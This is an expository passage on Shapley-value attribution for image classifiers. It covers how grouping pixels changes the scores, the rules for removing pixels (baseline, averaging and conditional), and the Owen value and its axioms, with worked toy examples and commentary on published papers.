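Merging also changes how much an object's size affects its score. Suppose an image has a 2,000-pixel object and an 8,000-pixel background, and a classifier outputs 1 only when all 10,000 pixels are visible. The only interaction contains every pixel. If the background is grouped too, the Shapley value divides that interaction equally among the groups.

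| Players | Object's score |
|---|---|
| 10,000 single pixels | 0.2 (pixel sum) |
| The object and 8,000 single background pixels | 1/8,001, or about 0.0001 |
| The object and one background segment | 0.5 |
| The object and nine background segments | 0.1 |

The classifier depends on the object equally in every row. With single pixels, the object's score is its share of the image's area, so doubling the resolution wouldn't change the score, but cropping the background would raise it. With segments, the object's area has no effect, but its score depends on how many segments the segmentation program cuts the background into, so a busy background that is cut into many segments would lower the score.

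This case is extreme because a useful classifier seldom needs every pixel, and some redundancy makes the scores much less sensitive to grouping. Suppose the output is instead 1 when at least 60% of the object's pixels and at least 60% of the background's pixels are visible. When pixels are added in random order, both areas reach their thresholds about 60% of the way through, and either may be last. The scores of the object's pixels then sum to about 0.49, close to the 0.5 the object gets as one of two segments.

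With nine equal background segments, the object gets the credit when at least six of them come before it. This happens in 4 out of 10 positions, so its score is 0.4, compared with 0.1 when the classifier needs everything. If the object is merged and the background stays as single pixels, the object's score is again about 0.4, compared with 0.0001 when the classifier needs everything. Segmentation still affects the score, but far less than it does when the classifier needs everything.

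Weighting groups by their size could restore the influence of area. *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure* (Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga, 2008) studies the Owen value and two variants that use such weights. If groups shared the interaction in the all-pixels example in proportion to their pixel counts, the object would score 0.2 however finely the program divided the background. However, large objects would get more credit simply for being large.

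### Why merging changes the scores of other players

In the all-needed game, merging the head and body raises the lead's score from 1/3 to 1/2. Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) show in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* that such changes are hard to avoid. Efficiency fixes the total of all scores, and merging doesn't change that total. So unless the group's score equals the sum of its members' old scores, the score of at least one player outside the group must change.

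Oesterle and colleagues reject both options. Against plain sums, they give the example of a computer system that fails only when both of its components fail. When both are working, either one is enough to explain why the system is running, so they argue that the pair shouldn't get a higher score than one component. Adding two positive scores would give the pair a higher score. They object to the other option because the remaining players' scores shouldn't change when those players' influence on the output hasn't changed.

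The second objection is weaker for Shapley values, which always depend on the list of players as well as the classifier. The lead can score 1/3 in one game and 1/2 in the other without contradiction. But the scores are hard to compare in practice, because a map with single pixels and a map with merged objects can give the same patch of background different scores, and the difference is not evidence about the classifier.

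The dilemma disappears if group scores don't have to add up. Oesterle and colleagues propose a score of this kind, which compares how likely the observed output is when only the group's values are fixed with how likely it is when nothing is fixed:

score = 1 − log P(output, with the group fixed) / log P(output)

A group scores 1 if it guarantees the output. Suppose one component of the computer system fails 10% of the time and the other fails 80% of the time, independently. When both work, each component scores 1 and so does the pair, as Oesterle and colleagues wanted. When both have failed, the component that rarely fails scores about 0.9, the other scores about 0.1, and the pair scores 1.

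This score depends on how often events occur, unlike a Shapley value with a fixed baseline. The components have identical roles in the system, but the rarer failure gets nearly all of the higher score. Oesterle and colleagues intended this because they consider a rare event the more interesting explanation. For an image classifier, the method would need a distribution for filling in the unfixed pixels, so it would measure something different from merging pixels in the game used here.

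### A group score that differs from the merged player's score

Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, set out to explain why a group's score can differ from its pixel sum. They call the mismatch a conflict of attributions. Their Definition 3.1 describes it as a difference between a group's score under one partition of the input and the sum of its members' scores under another, which matches the comparison in the three games above. (They use "coalition" for a fixed group of variables.)

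They describe the classifier's output with two types of interaction. An AND interaction, like I(T), contributes when every member of a set is visible, while an OR interaction contributes when at least one is. To find them, they split v into an AND part and an OR part, choosing the split that makes the interactions sparsest.

Their Theorem 3.2 shows that the Shapley value divides both types of interaction equally among the members of the set T. The Banzhaf value averages a player's marginal contributions, weighting every coalition equally. By Theorem 3.3, it gives each member of T a share of 1/2^(|T| − 1), so these shares need not add up to the whole interaction.

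Zheng and colleagues then define their own score for a group G, the coalition attribution:

A(G) = Σ (|G| / |T|) × [ I_and(T) + I_or(T) ], summed over every T that contains all of G

By Theorem 3.4, the Shapley values of the pixels in a group G sum to the group's score, A(G), plus a remainder from interactions that include some but not all of the group. By Theorem 3.6, each pixel's Shapley value equals A(G)/|G| plus its share of the interactions that include the pixel but not the whole group. A corollary is that the pixel and group scores do not conflict when there are no such partial interactions.

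The algebra is correct, but the coalition attribution A(G) isn't the merged player's Shapley value. In the "any two" game, with AND interactions alone, two sets contain both the head and the body. The pair has an interaction of 1 and contributes 2/2 × 1 = 1. The full set has an interaction of −2 and contributes 2/3 × (−2) = −4/3. A(G) is therefore −1/3, while the merged player's Shapley value is 1. Theorem 3.4 still holds, because the two partial interactions, head with lead and body with lead, contribute 1/2 each, and adding them to A(G) gives the pixel sum of 2/3.

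So the theorems explain the gap between the pixel sum and the new score, but not the gap in Definition 3.1 when the ordinary Shapley value scores both partitions. Two simple cases separate them:

- When the classifier needs all three parts, there are no partial interactions. The corollary reports no conflict, and A(G) equals the pixel sum of 2/3. But merging changes the score to 1/2.
- When the classifier needs only the head and the lead, the interaction covers just one member of the group. Theorem 3.4 assigns the whole pixel sum of 1/2 to the conflict and leaves A(G) at zero. But merging changes nothing, because the merged player also scores 1/2.

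The coalition attribution also depends on how one describes the classifier. In the game where any one of the three parts is enough, A(G) for the head and body is −1/3 if the outputs are described with AND interactions alone, but 2/3 if the same outputs are described with a single OR interaction of all three parts. The merged player scores 1/2 in both cases, since its formula uses only the outputs. The choice of description isn't arbitrary, because Zheng and colleagues prefer sparse interactions, which favours the OR description here.

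The requirement that T contain the whole group produces stranger scores for objects made of many pixels. If a classifier adds up the separate effects of an object's pixels, the object's coalition attribution is zero, because no interaction contains them all. The score is also zero if the object includes even one pixel that the classifier ignores, as Zheng and colleagues' dummy axiom requires. In the 60-of-100 game, AND interactions alone give the object a score of about 8 × 10²⁷ when the output is 1.

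The decomposition is more useful for measuring how far a network treats a group as one unit than for estimating the object's total contribution. Zheng and colleagues use its two terms for this purpose, and they test their measures on functions whose interactions they chose in advance.

### Axioms for group scores, and an alternative to merging

Kępczyński and Skibski separate scores that measure what a group is worth from scores that measure its synergy, or what its members add by acting together. With AND interactions alone, the coalition attribution equals a score they classify as synergy, the Intersection Shapley value, multiplied by the group's size. A score of zero for an additive classifier is reasonable as a measure of synergy, but not as a measure of what the object contributes.

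They also identify the properties that lead to the merged player's value. It is the only group score that agrees with the Shapley value for groups of one and satisfies these five axioms:

- Linearity: the same condition as for single players.
- Symmetry: relabelling the players doesn't affect the scores.
- Dummy player: a player that adds the same amount to every coalition scores that amount on its own, and raises the score of any group it joins by that amount.
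- Null player out: deleting a null player from the game leaves the scores of all groups without that player unchanged.
- Dummy coalition: if a group always adds v(G) to the output, whichever outside players are visible, its score is v(G). (This takes v(∅) as zero.)

The pixel sum satisfies the first four axioms but violates the dummy coalition axiom, which Marichal and colleagues introduced. In the "any two" game, the head and body together add 1 whether or not the lead is visible, so the axiom requires the pair to score 1. Their pixel sum is 2/3, because it also counts images in which the lead is visible in place of the head or the body.

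This makes the axiom a fair test of whether merging suits a given question, though it doesn't determine which question someone should ask about a photograph. If the dog can only be present or absent as a whole, the lead's effect when only half the dog is present is irrelevant, and the score should be 1. If the question is about all the ways the classifier can use the parts, the axiom leaves out relevant evidence.

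Kępczyński and Skibski object to both merging and summing, using an example that is easy to adapt to images. A bird classifier adds 1 when the head and wing are both visible, and another 1 when the tail and foot are both visible. For both {head, wing} and {head, tail}, the pixel scores sum to 1 and the merged score is 1. But masking the head and wing lowers the output by 1, while masking the head and tail lowers it by 2.

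The Union Shapley value scores a group by removing its members one at a time. It adds up the Shapley value each member has just before its removal, in the game without the members already removed. The order of removal doesn't affect the total. In the bird example, the head scores 1/2. After the head is removed, the wing scores 0 because it has lost its partner, but the tail still scores 1/2. The pair {head, wing} therefore gets 1/2 and {head, tail} gets 1.

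The Union Shapley value of a group is the sum of I(T)/|T| over all sets T that contain at least one of its members, counting each set once, where I(T) is the interaction of T. The Intersection Shapley value sums the same terms over only the sets that contain the whole group. For any two players, the union and intersection values add up to the sum of their Shapley values.

The next table returns to the head, body and lead, and compares the scores for the head and body as a group.

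| Condition for an output of 1 | Sum of separate scores | Merged player | Union Shapley value | Coalition attribution, AND interactions only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three parts visible | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| At least one part visible | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | −1/3 |
| At least two parts visible | 2/3 | 1 | 5/6 | −1/3 |

No column has different values for all three classifiers. The merged score is the same for complete dependence and complete substitution, while the Union Shapley value differs between them. But the union value is the same for "any one" and "any two", which have different merged scores.

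The union value has a serious drawback for images, because the scores of separate objects needn't add up to the output. When all n players are necessary for an output of 1, every group, including the set of all players, has a union value of 1/n. In the example with 10,000 necessary pixels, the object and the background would each score 0.0001, although the output is 1.

Kępczyński and Skibski trace the choice between union and sum to this game, in which every player is necessary. If all groups should score the same, because losing any one of them destroys all the value, the remaining axioms lead to the Union Shapley value. If a group should score in proportion to its size, they lead to the sum. Merging m of the n players gives the group a score of 1/(n − m + 1), which fits neither principle. Their support for the union value is theoretical, and they leave tests on groups of similar features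 in machine learning to future work.

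## Correlated pixels and the rule for removing them

All the games so far replace missing pixels with a fixed baseline. Correlations in the data can then affect the scores only through what the classifier learned in training and through the choice of groups, for example when a program clusters pixels of similar colour. Other rules fill in the missing pixels from the data, and one of them makes v depend directly on the correlations.

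### Three rules for filling in removed pixels

Let f be the classifier's output for the chosen class, x the image to be explained, S the set of visible pixels and R the set of removed ones. Let b be a baseline and X an image drawn at random from the data. The three rules are:

- Baseline removal: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R)
- Removal by averaging: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]
- Conditional removal: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

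Removal by averaging fills in the missing pixels from random images, regardless of what those images show elsewhere, and averages over them. Conditional removal uses only images that match the visible pixels. If one leg of a cow is hidden, a grey baseline puts a grey patch in its place, averaging pastes in whatever other photographs have at that position, and conditional removal fills in what usually appears beside the rest of such a cow, most often a leg.

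### Two pixels that are always equal

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a two-pixel example of how the rules differ. In every image, the pixels are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The classifier outputs the value of the first pixel and ignores the second. The table shows v for an image in which both pixels are 1, with a mid-grey baseline of 0.5.

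| Visible pixels | Grey baseline, or averaging | Conditional removal |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| first | 1 | 1 |
| second | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the first pixel | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shapley value of the second pixel | 0 | 0.25 |
| Merged pair | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rules disagree only when the second pixel alone is visible. Under conditional removal, the first pixel must then also be 1, so the output is already 1. Whichever pixel is revealed first therefore gets all the credit, and each is revealed first in half of the orders.

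Merging the pixels removes the disagreement because they are then always shown or hidden together. The totals match here because the grey baseline gives the same output as the average image. With a black baseline, the output for the blank image would be 0, and the first pixel and the merged pair would each score 1.

The interaction between the two pixels is zero with a grey baseline and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5 with conditional removal. The classifier uses only one of the pixels, so this nonzero interaction in v comes from their correlation in the data.

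Under conditional removal, correlation alone can make an object's merged score differ from the sum of its pixels' scores, which can't happen with a fixed baseline. Suppose three pixels are always equal, the classifier again reads only the first, and the first two belong to an object. Under conditional removal, any one visible pixel is enough to raise the output from 0.5 to 1, so each pixel scores 1/6 and the object's two pixels sum to 1/3. Merging them lowers the object's score to 1/4. With a grey baseline, the sum and the merged score are both 1/2.

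### When the groups are independent

For any model, the two rules that draw on the data agree on whole groups if the groups are statistically independent of one another. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove this in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*.

The proof is short. Divide the pixels into groups that are jointly independent, let A be any union of these groups, and let B be all the remaining pixels. Independence means that knowing X_A does not change the distribution of X_B. Conditional removal averages f(x_A, X_B) over the distribution of X_B given X_A = x_A, while the other rule averages the same function over the ordinary distribution of X_B. These distributions are identical, so the averages are too:

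E[ f(x_A, X_B) | X_A = x_A ] = E[ f(x_A, X_B) ]

When each group is a single player, every coalition is a union of groups, so the two rules produce the same game and the same Shapley values, no matter how strongly the pixels inside a group are correlated.

The result doesn't cover pixel sums, because the game with separate pixels includes coalitions that split a group. Miroshnikov and colleagues show this with a model that outputs the product x₂x₃, where x₁ and x₂ are correlated and x₃ is independent of both. Suppose each pixel is −1 or 1 with equal probability, x₁ always equals x₂, and all three pixels are 1 in the image being explained. If x₁ and x₂ are merged into one group, the group scores 1/2 under both rules. The sum of their separate scores is 1/2 under averaging but 1/3 under conditional removal. Under conditional removal, x₁ reveals the value of x₂, so x₃ needs only one of them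 to produce the full output, as in Shapley's glove market with x₃ as the single left glove.

The result also does not cover a fixed baseline, which can differ from both of the other rules even for one pixel. Suppose a pixel is always black or white, and a classifier outputs 1 for either color and 0 for grey. Masking the pixel with grey lowers the output to 0, but replacing it with values from other images leaves the output at 1.

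#### Cows and grass

Objects and their backgrounds rarely meet the independence condition. Cows usually stand on grass, for example, so seeing either one makes the other more likely.

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show a cow, and grass appears in 90% of the photographs with a cow and 10% of those without one. A classifier outputs 1 if it finds grass and 0 otherwise, and ignores cows. In a photograph with both, the cow and the grass are each treated as one player. Under averaging, the grass scores 0.5 and the cow 0. Under conditional removal, the cow alone raises the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, so the cow scores 0.2 and the grass 0.3.

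Even with all the cow's pixels merged, the removal rules still give different scores, because the cow is correlated with the background. Merging the cow with the grass would make the rules give the same score, but that score would cover both, so the cow's contribution could no longer be separated from the grass's.

Independence would usually fail even if cows appeared equally often on every kind of background, because the group "cow" is a set of pixel positions in one photograph. In other photographs these positions show other things, and the colours just inside the outline still resemble those just outside it.

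### Unrealistic masked images

One reason to use conditional removal despite its complications is that the other rules test the classifier on images unlike any it was trained on. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) keep a scattered set of pixels from a handwritten digit and fill the rest from other digits, and the results look like noise. Real images lie on or near what they call the data manifold, the small part of the space of possible images that the data occupies. A classifier's behaviour off the manifold is largely uncontrolled, so scores computed from images there may reflect that behaviour.

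They tested how much this matters on artificial data with a known answer. Each data point had 20 features. In ordinary points, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the 1% of points that were outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features had the five highest scores. Averaging failed this test far more often than conditional removal did. It failed for a quarter of the outliers with very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level.

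The cause was visible in the model's outputs. Averaging combined features from points with different hidden values, which created new outliers that the model detected. The experiment is strong evidence that averaging can misidentify what is unusual about a data point, but weaker evidence about which features the model relies on, because the correct answer came from how the data were generated and not from the model's internal workings.

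Merging pixels into regions makes the masked images look less unnatural, whatever the removal rule. An image with 784 separate pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ masks, most of which are speckled. An image divided into only an object and a background has four, two of which keep one region whole and remove the other. Averaging can also fill a removed region from a single photograph, which preserves the dependence among the removed features, as Janzing and colleagues point out about the rule in general. The masked image then looks unnatural mainly at the border between the regions. If the region is filled with grey instead, a cow-shaped hole still has the outline of a cow, and a classifier that responds to outlines may not treat the cow as missing.

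### Conditional removal in practice

For most images in a real dataset, no other image matches the visible pixels exactly, so conditional removal needs a model that predicts the missing pixels.

#### Replacing patches one at a time

Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, adapted prediction difference analysis, an earlier method that removes one feature from the complete input and measures the change in the prediction. Its score is the change in the log-odds of the class:

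score = log₂ odds(class, complete image) − log₂ odds(class, feature removed)

The odds are p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the class. If removing a feature lowers p from 0.9 to 0.5, the odds fall from 9 to 1 and the score is about 3.2.

Zintgraf and colleagues made two changes. They removed a patch of 10 × 10 pixels instead of a single pixel, and they filled it with values predicted from the rest of a surrounding 14 × 14 window. They predicted these values using a multivariate normal distribution, which describes each pixel by its average, spread and correlations with the others. They drew ten samples for each patch and averaged the classifier's output over them. They slid the patch across the image, covering most pixels many times, and each pixel's score was the average over all the patches that contained it.

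They applied the method to photographs from the ImageNet collection and three networks: AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. Analysing one photograph took between 20 and 70 minutes. Conditional sampling produced maps more concentrated on the object than those made by pasting in patches from other photographs. In a picture of a saxophone, pasting also gave high scores to pixels that were easy to predict from their neighbours. They compared the maps visually, however, and a more concentrated map doesn't necessarily describe the classifier more accurately.

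Removing a single pixel had a measurable effect on AlexNet, although Zintgraf and colleagues had expected none. This is evidence against assuming that real classifiers behave like the oracle in Khakzar and colleagues' thought experiment. The maps made by removing single pixels were still hard to interpret, especially the signs of the scores. Larger patches gave smoother maps, but very large ones made them blurry.

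Conditional removal gives another reason to use patches. To score highly, a pixel must matter to the classifier and be hard to predict from its neighbours. In the example with two equal pixels, removing either one from the complete image changes nothing, because the other reveals its value. Both therefore score zero, including the only pixel the classifier reads. A patch is harder to reconstruct from its surroundings than a single pixel, so removing it takes away more information.

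The method doesn't use coalitions, so it doesn't produce Shapley values. It also conditions only on a narrow band around each patch, so it fills in a patch of cow from nearby colours and textures without using the field behind the animal.

#### Shapley values on the data manifold

Frye and colleagues introduced conditional removal into the Shapley calculation in two ways. The first method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images into short codes and reconstructs them, to generate plausible complete images from the visible pixels. The classifier's average output on these images estimates v(S). The second method trains a separate network to predict the classifier's output for the complete image directly from the masked image. Training minimises the squared error of this prediction, which moves it towards the classifier's average output given the visible pixels.

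They tested both on a network that classified black-and-white handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The table gives the average squared difference between v(S) and the output for the complete image.

| How v(S) was calculated | Error |
|---|---|
| Averaging over other digits | 0.0448 |
| Generating the missing pixels | 0.0257 |
| Predicting the output directly | 0.0121 |

The conditional average minimises this error by definition. The table therefore shows that the second network approximates conditional removal better than the autoencoder does, but it can't show that conditional removal is the right rule.

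The maps for randomly chosen digits also changed. Conditional removal made the pen strokes clearly visible, while averaging spread weaker scores across the area around the digit. The totals were the same, so only the division of credit differed. Averaging also gave the classifier little useful information until most pixels were visible, whereas conditional removal let it respond to far fewer.

That last result follows from filling in pixels well. Once a few strokes identify a digit, a good generator can fill in the rest, so the pixels revealed early in an order get most of the credit. Each pixel's score then depends partly on how well the generator can predict its value.

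#### Generative models for larger images

Inpainting, in which a generative model fills a hole with plausible content, is the natural tool for photographs. Frye and colleagues cite two early image methods from 2019 that follow the data distribution in this way, one by Chang and colleagues and one by Agarwal, Schonfeld and Nguyen.

*Manifold-based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation* (2024) takes a related approach to radar images. It trains StyleGAN2, an image generator, to turn a short code into an image, and a second network to recover the code from an image. The aim is to replace high-dimensional, dependent features with a lower-dimensional description of the data. The stated motivation is that the traditional Shapley method assumes independent features, but the Shapley formula itself makes no assumption about the data. Independence is needed only when averaging is used to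 approximate conditional removal.

The choice of players still matters with a better generator. If most of a cow is visible, a good inpainting model will restore a missing ear, so the ear will seem unimportant however much the classifier depends on ears. If the whole cow is missing, the inpainting model must fill the gap using only the field around it, and will sometimes paint another cow. The measured effect of the cow then depends on both the classifier and how often the inpainting model paints another cow.

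### The dispute over the right rule

When Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP, they defined v by conditional removal. They then assumed that features were independent so they could approximate v by averaging. Critics have since disagreed about whether the mistake was in the approximation or the definition.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, keep the definition of v(S) as a conditional average. They think v(S) should be the best estimate of the model's output given only the features in S, and the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. They developed several ways to approximate it and tested them on simulated data. In one test with ten features, the usual version of SHAP had a mean absolute error of 1.182, compared with 0.199 for their best method.

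These errors measure the distance from the exact conditional scores. They show that averaging is a poor substitute for conditional removal when features are dependent, but someone who rejects the conditional definition has no reason to call the difference an error.

Janzing and colleagues do reject it. They treat the model as a physical system whose inputs cause its output. In their view, finding out what an input does means setting it to a value and leaving the others alone, as in an experiment. Setting the second of the two equal pixels to 1 would not change the first pixel, even though seeing a 1 there reveals the first pixel's value. The other inputs should therefore keep their ordinary distribution, as they do under averaging. They conclude that SHAP's approximation was already correct and that trying to improve it by conditioning is a mistake.

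Their most direct evidence is the ignored pixel with a score of 0.25. The null player axiom allows this score because the axiom applies to v, and this pixel does change v under conditional removal. But a user who sees a positive score will naturally, and wrongly, conclude that the classifier uses the pixel.

Frye and colleagues reply that a model's dependence on its inputs can be misleading. A second classifier that reads only the second pixel gives the same output as the first classifier on every real image, yet averaging gives all the credit to a different pixel for each classifier. Conditional removal gives the pixels the same scores for both classifiers.

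They show the practical risk with a network trained on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They fine-tuned it to respond less to the entry for the person's sex, and the new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. Averaging gave sex a score of zero in the new network, while conditional removal gave the two networks similar scores.

The zero is correct for the entry for sex, which the new network had learned to ignore. The predictions could still be related to sex, because other entries can carry the same information. Conditional removal detects that information but doesn't show which entries the network used to get it. In a further test with ten yes-or-no features, the conditional scores of one fixed model agreed with the accuracy gains from training a separate model on every subset of features. This supports reading conditional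 scores as a measure of what each feature reveals about the outcome.

*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a third position, that one should set features instead of merely observing them, but include the effects that features have on one another in the real world. For example, two features may always be equal, with the model using only the first. If the first causes the second, the second gets no credit, because setting it does not change the first. If the second causes the first, the second gets half the credit. The direction of causation matters for features such as income and debt, but probably not for pixels, which rarely cause one another. Two pixels on a cow match because they show the same animal, and changing one in the image file doesn't change the other. With no effects between pixels, this approach gives the same answer as averaging.

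Miroshnikov and colleagues suggest conditional removal for scientific questions about the data and averaging for explaining the model itself. By that standard, a map meant to show which parts of a photograph a classifier uses should not give credit to a cow that the classifier ignores. Averaging or a fixed baseline is better suited to such a map, although both have to be checked for the effects of unrealistic images. Conditional removal is better suited to finding which parts of the photograph contain the information behind the output.

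#### Grouping dependent features

Both sides of the dispute have considered grouping helpful. Aas and colleagues cluster features by the strength of their correlations and add up the scores in each cluster, since a large effect spread over many features can otherwise go unnoticed. They applied this to a model that predicted mortgage defaults from 28 features, which formed 12 clusters. For one customer, the same cluster lowered the predicted risk more than any other under the usual version of SHAP but raised it the most under their own method.

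Grouping correlated features thus did not make the removal rules agree, even about the direction of an effect. This does not contradict the independence result, which assumes that the groups are independent and that each group is merged into a single player. This example instead summed the scores of separate features, and its clusters may not have been independent.

Some methods score groups without removing any pixels. Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, score a group by how consistently its features rise and fall with the model's output across a dataset. This needs no masked images or further runs of the model. But each of the two equal pixels would get the maximum score of 1, because the pixel the model ignores always has the same value as the one it uses. The method measures association, so it can't distinguish features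 the classifier uses from features that are only correlated with them.

### Rankings of interchangeable features

The example of two classifiers that read different but equal pixels also explains the theorem of Caraker and colleagues about ranking features across retrained models. The theorem involves three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: if a model gives one feature a higher score than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
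- Stable: the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, training can produce one model in which the first feature scores higher and another in which the second does. A complete ranking must place one of the two above the other, and a stable ranking must keep that order for both models. The order is then wrong for one of the models, so the ranking isn't faithful to both.

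Correlation makes the assumption plausible but plays no other part in this argument. Caraker and colleagues derive the assumption for features that play equivalent roles in the data, when training is random and has no built-in bias toward either one. The assumption can fail if training always produces the same model or if one feature is clearly more useful than the other.

It is unclear from their experiments how much more useful this is. With a correlation of 0.9, 40% of rankings in one table still reversed when the two features' effects were 1.25 and 0.75. In another table, none reversed for the same effects, or even for effects of 1.1 and 0.9.

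They also prove that conditional removal doesn't avoid the problem when the features have equal effects and equivalent causal roles. A small change to the two-pixel example shows why. Suppose the pixels match in 95% of images (a correlation of 0.9), and take an image in which both are 1. For the classifier that reads only the first pixel, conditional removal gives the first pixel a score of 0.275 and the second 0.225. For the classifier that reads only the second, the scores are reversed. The gap is 0.05, compared with 0.5 under averaging, but the order still depends on which classifier training produces. If the pixels always match, their scores are tied for both classifiers, which makes the ranking stable but no longer complete.

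Caraker and colleagues also recommend accepting ties. They average the scores over many trained models, which gives interchangeable features nearly equal scores. On artificial data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the rate of reversals within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%.

One response to the theorem is to group interchangeable features and rank only the groups. A merged pair of equal pixels scores 0.5 whichever pixel the classifier uses, so retraining can't change the pair's rank by shifting reliance between them. But Caraker and colleagues assume that features in different groups are independent, and the theorem applies to groups just as it does to single features. If cows and grass predict a label about equally well, the classifier may rely mostly on the animal after one training run and mostly on the field after the next. The cow and the grass could then still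 swap ranks, even with the cow's pixels merged.

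## Scoring pixels while respecting groups

Merging an object's pixels gives the object one score but no information about its parts. The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, gives every pixel its own score and makes the scores in a group add up to the group's merged score. Like the Shapley value, it averages marginal contributions, but over fewer orderings of the pixels.

### Groups join whole, then pixels join within their group

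The Owen value requires the players, here pixels, to be divided into groups beforehand, with each pixel in exactly one group. It averages a pixel's marginal contributions over all the orders in which each group's pixels appear consecutively. While one group's pixels are appearing, every other group is either wholly visible or wholly masked. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes this as applying the Shapley value twice, between the groups and then within them.

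Let there be k groups, and let player i belong to a group G with m members. H is any set of the other groups, Q is the set of all players in those groups, and S is any set of i's fellow members in G. In the form that Rashid and colleagues use, the Owen value sums over every H and every S:

Ωᵢ = Σ_H Σ_S [ 1 / (k × C(k − 1, |H|)) ] × [ 1 / (m × C(m − 1, |S|)) ] × [ v(Q ∪ S ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ S) ]

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The first two brackets are ordinary Shapley weights in a different notation, one for the groups that come before G and one for the members of G that come before i.

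Rashid and colleagues give an example with six players in the groups {1, 2}, {3, 4, 5} and {6}. The Owen value of player 1 is a weighted sum of eight marginal contributions, and the table lists their weights.

| Other groups already visible | Weight with player 2 masked | Weight with player 2 visible |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {3, 4, 5} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {6} | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {3, 4, 5} and {6} | 1/6 | 1/6 |

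The weights add up to 1. The Shapley value of player 1 would use 32 marginal contributions, but the Owen value uses only 8 of them. It leaves out the 24 whose coalitions contain only part of {3, 4, 5}, such as {3, 6}.

The dog's head, body and lead from the earlier toy games show how grouping affects the scores. When the head and body form one group, only four of the six orders remain, because the lead can't come between them. The next table shows which part gets the credit in each order.

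| Order of appearance | All three needed | Any two suffice |
|---|---|---|
| head, body, lead | lead | body |
| body, head, lead | lead | head |
| lead, head, body | body | head |
| lead, body, head | head | body |
| Owen values of head, body, lead | 1/4, 1/4, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |

All the Shapley values in these games were 1/3. The Owen values of the head and body add up to 1/2 in one game and 1 in the other, which is what the two parts scored when merged into a single player.

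This always happens, because when a group's pixels are revealed consecutively, their marginal contributions add up to the effect of revealing the whole group. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, credit Eyal Winter with the general result that a group's Owen values sum to its Shapley value in the game where each group is a single player.

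In terms of interactions, the Owen value splits I(T) equally among the groups that have members in T, then splits each group's share equally among those members. When T is a pair, each player gets half of I(T), whether or not the two are in the same group. The Owen value can therefore differ from the Shapley value only when the classifier has interactions among three or more players.

Grouping doesn't make the scores of individual pixels large. In the 60-of-100 game, with the object's pixels as one group, each pixel's Owen value is 1/100, the same as its Shapley value. The group's total is still the better guide to the object's effect.

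### Owen's axioms

Owen derived the value from five properties, which Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, give in Winter's wording. Three of them, efficiency, additivity and the null player property, carry over from the Shapley value (additivity is linearity for the sum of two games). The other two replace ordinary symmetry:

- Symmetry within groups: two members of the same group get equal scores if swapping them never changes the value of a coalition.
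- Symmetry between groups: two groups get equal totals if swapping them never changes the output in the game between groups.

The uniqueness proof can follow the one for the Shapley value. In an "all-needed" game on a set T, players outside T score zero, the groups that contain members of T get equal totals, and the members of T within each group get equal scores. Additivity then determines the scores in every other game.

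Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya show that one condition, marginality, can replace additivity and the null player property. Marginality requires a player's score to depend only on that player's own marginal contributions. He et al. use a stronger version, in which the score depends only on the player's contributions to coalitions made of whole outside groups and some other members of the player's own group. This is why the lead scores zero when any two parts suffice, as it did after merging.

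Naudot and colleagues note that ordinary symmetry no longer holds across groups. The earlier classifier needs all 10,000 pixels, 2,000 in the object and 8,000 in the background. If the object and background are the two groups, each gets 1/2, so an object pixel scores 1/4,000 and a background pixel 1/16,000. In a heatmap, the object looks four times as bright because it is smaller, even though the classifier depends on every pixel equally.

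### O-Shap's group axioms

In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng propose a different set of axioms for images. They keep efficiency and linearity but replace the other Shapley axioms with two conditions:

- Group symmetry: two pixels in a group get equal scores if they have the same effect on every coalition of other pixels from that group.
- Group dummy: if adding a whole group never changes the output, whichever other groups are visible, every pixel in the group scores zero.

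They present the Owen value as the only rule that satisfies all four conditions and cite Owen for the proof. But Owen's proof uses different axioms, and the Owen value violates both of the new conditions.

A group of two pixels is enough to test the group dummy axiom. Let v({1}) = 1 and v({2}) = v({1, 2}) = v(∅) = 0, so that pixel 1 raises the output and pixel 2 cancels the increase. Adding the whole group changes nothing, so the axiom requires both pixels to score zero. There are two orders:

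- If pixel 1 comes first, it contributes 1 and pixel 2 contributes −1.
- If pixel 2 comes first, both contribute 0.

The Owen values are therefore 1/2 and −1/2. They sum to zero because the group adds nothing.

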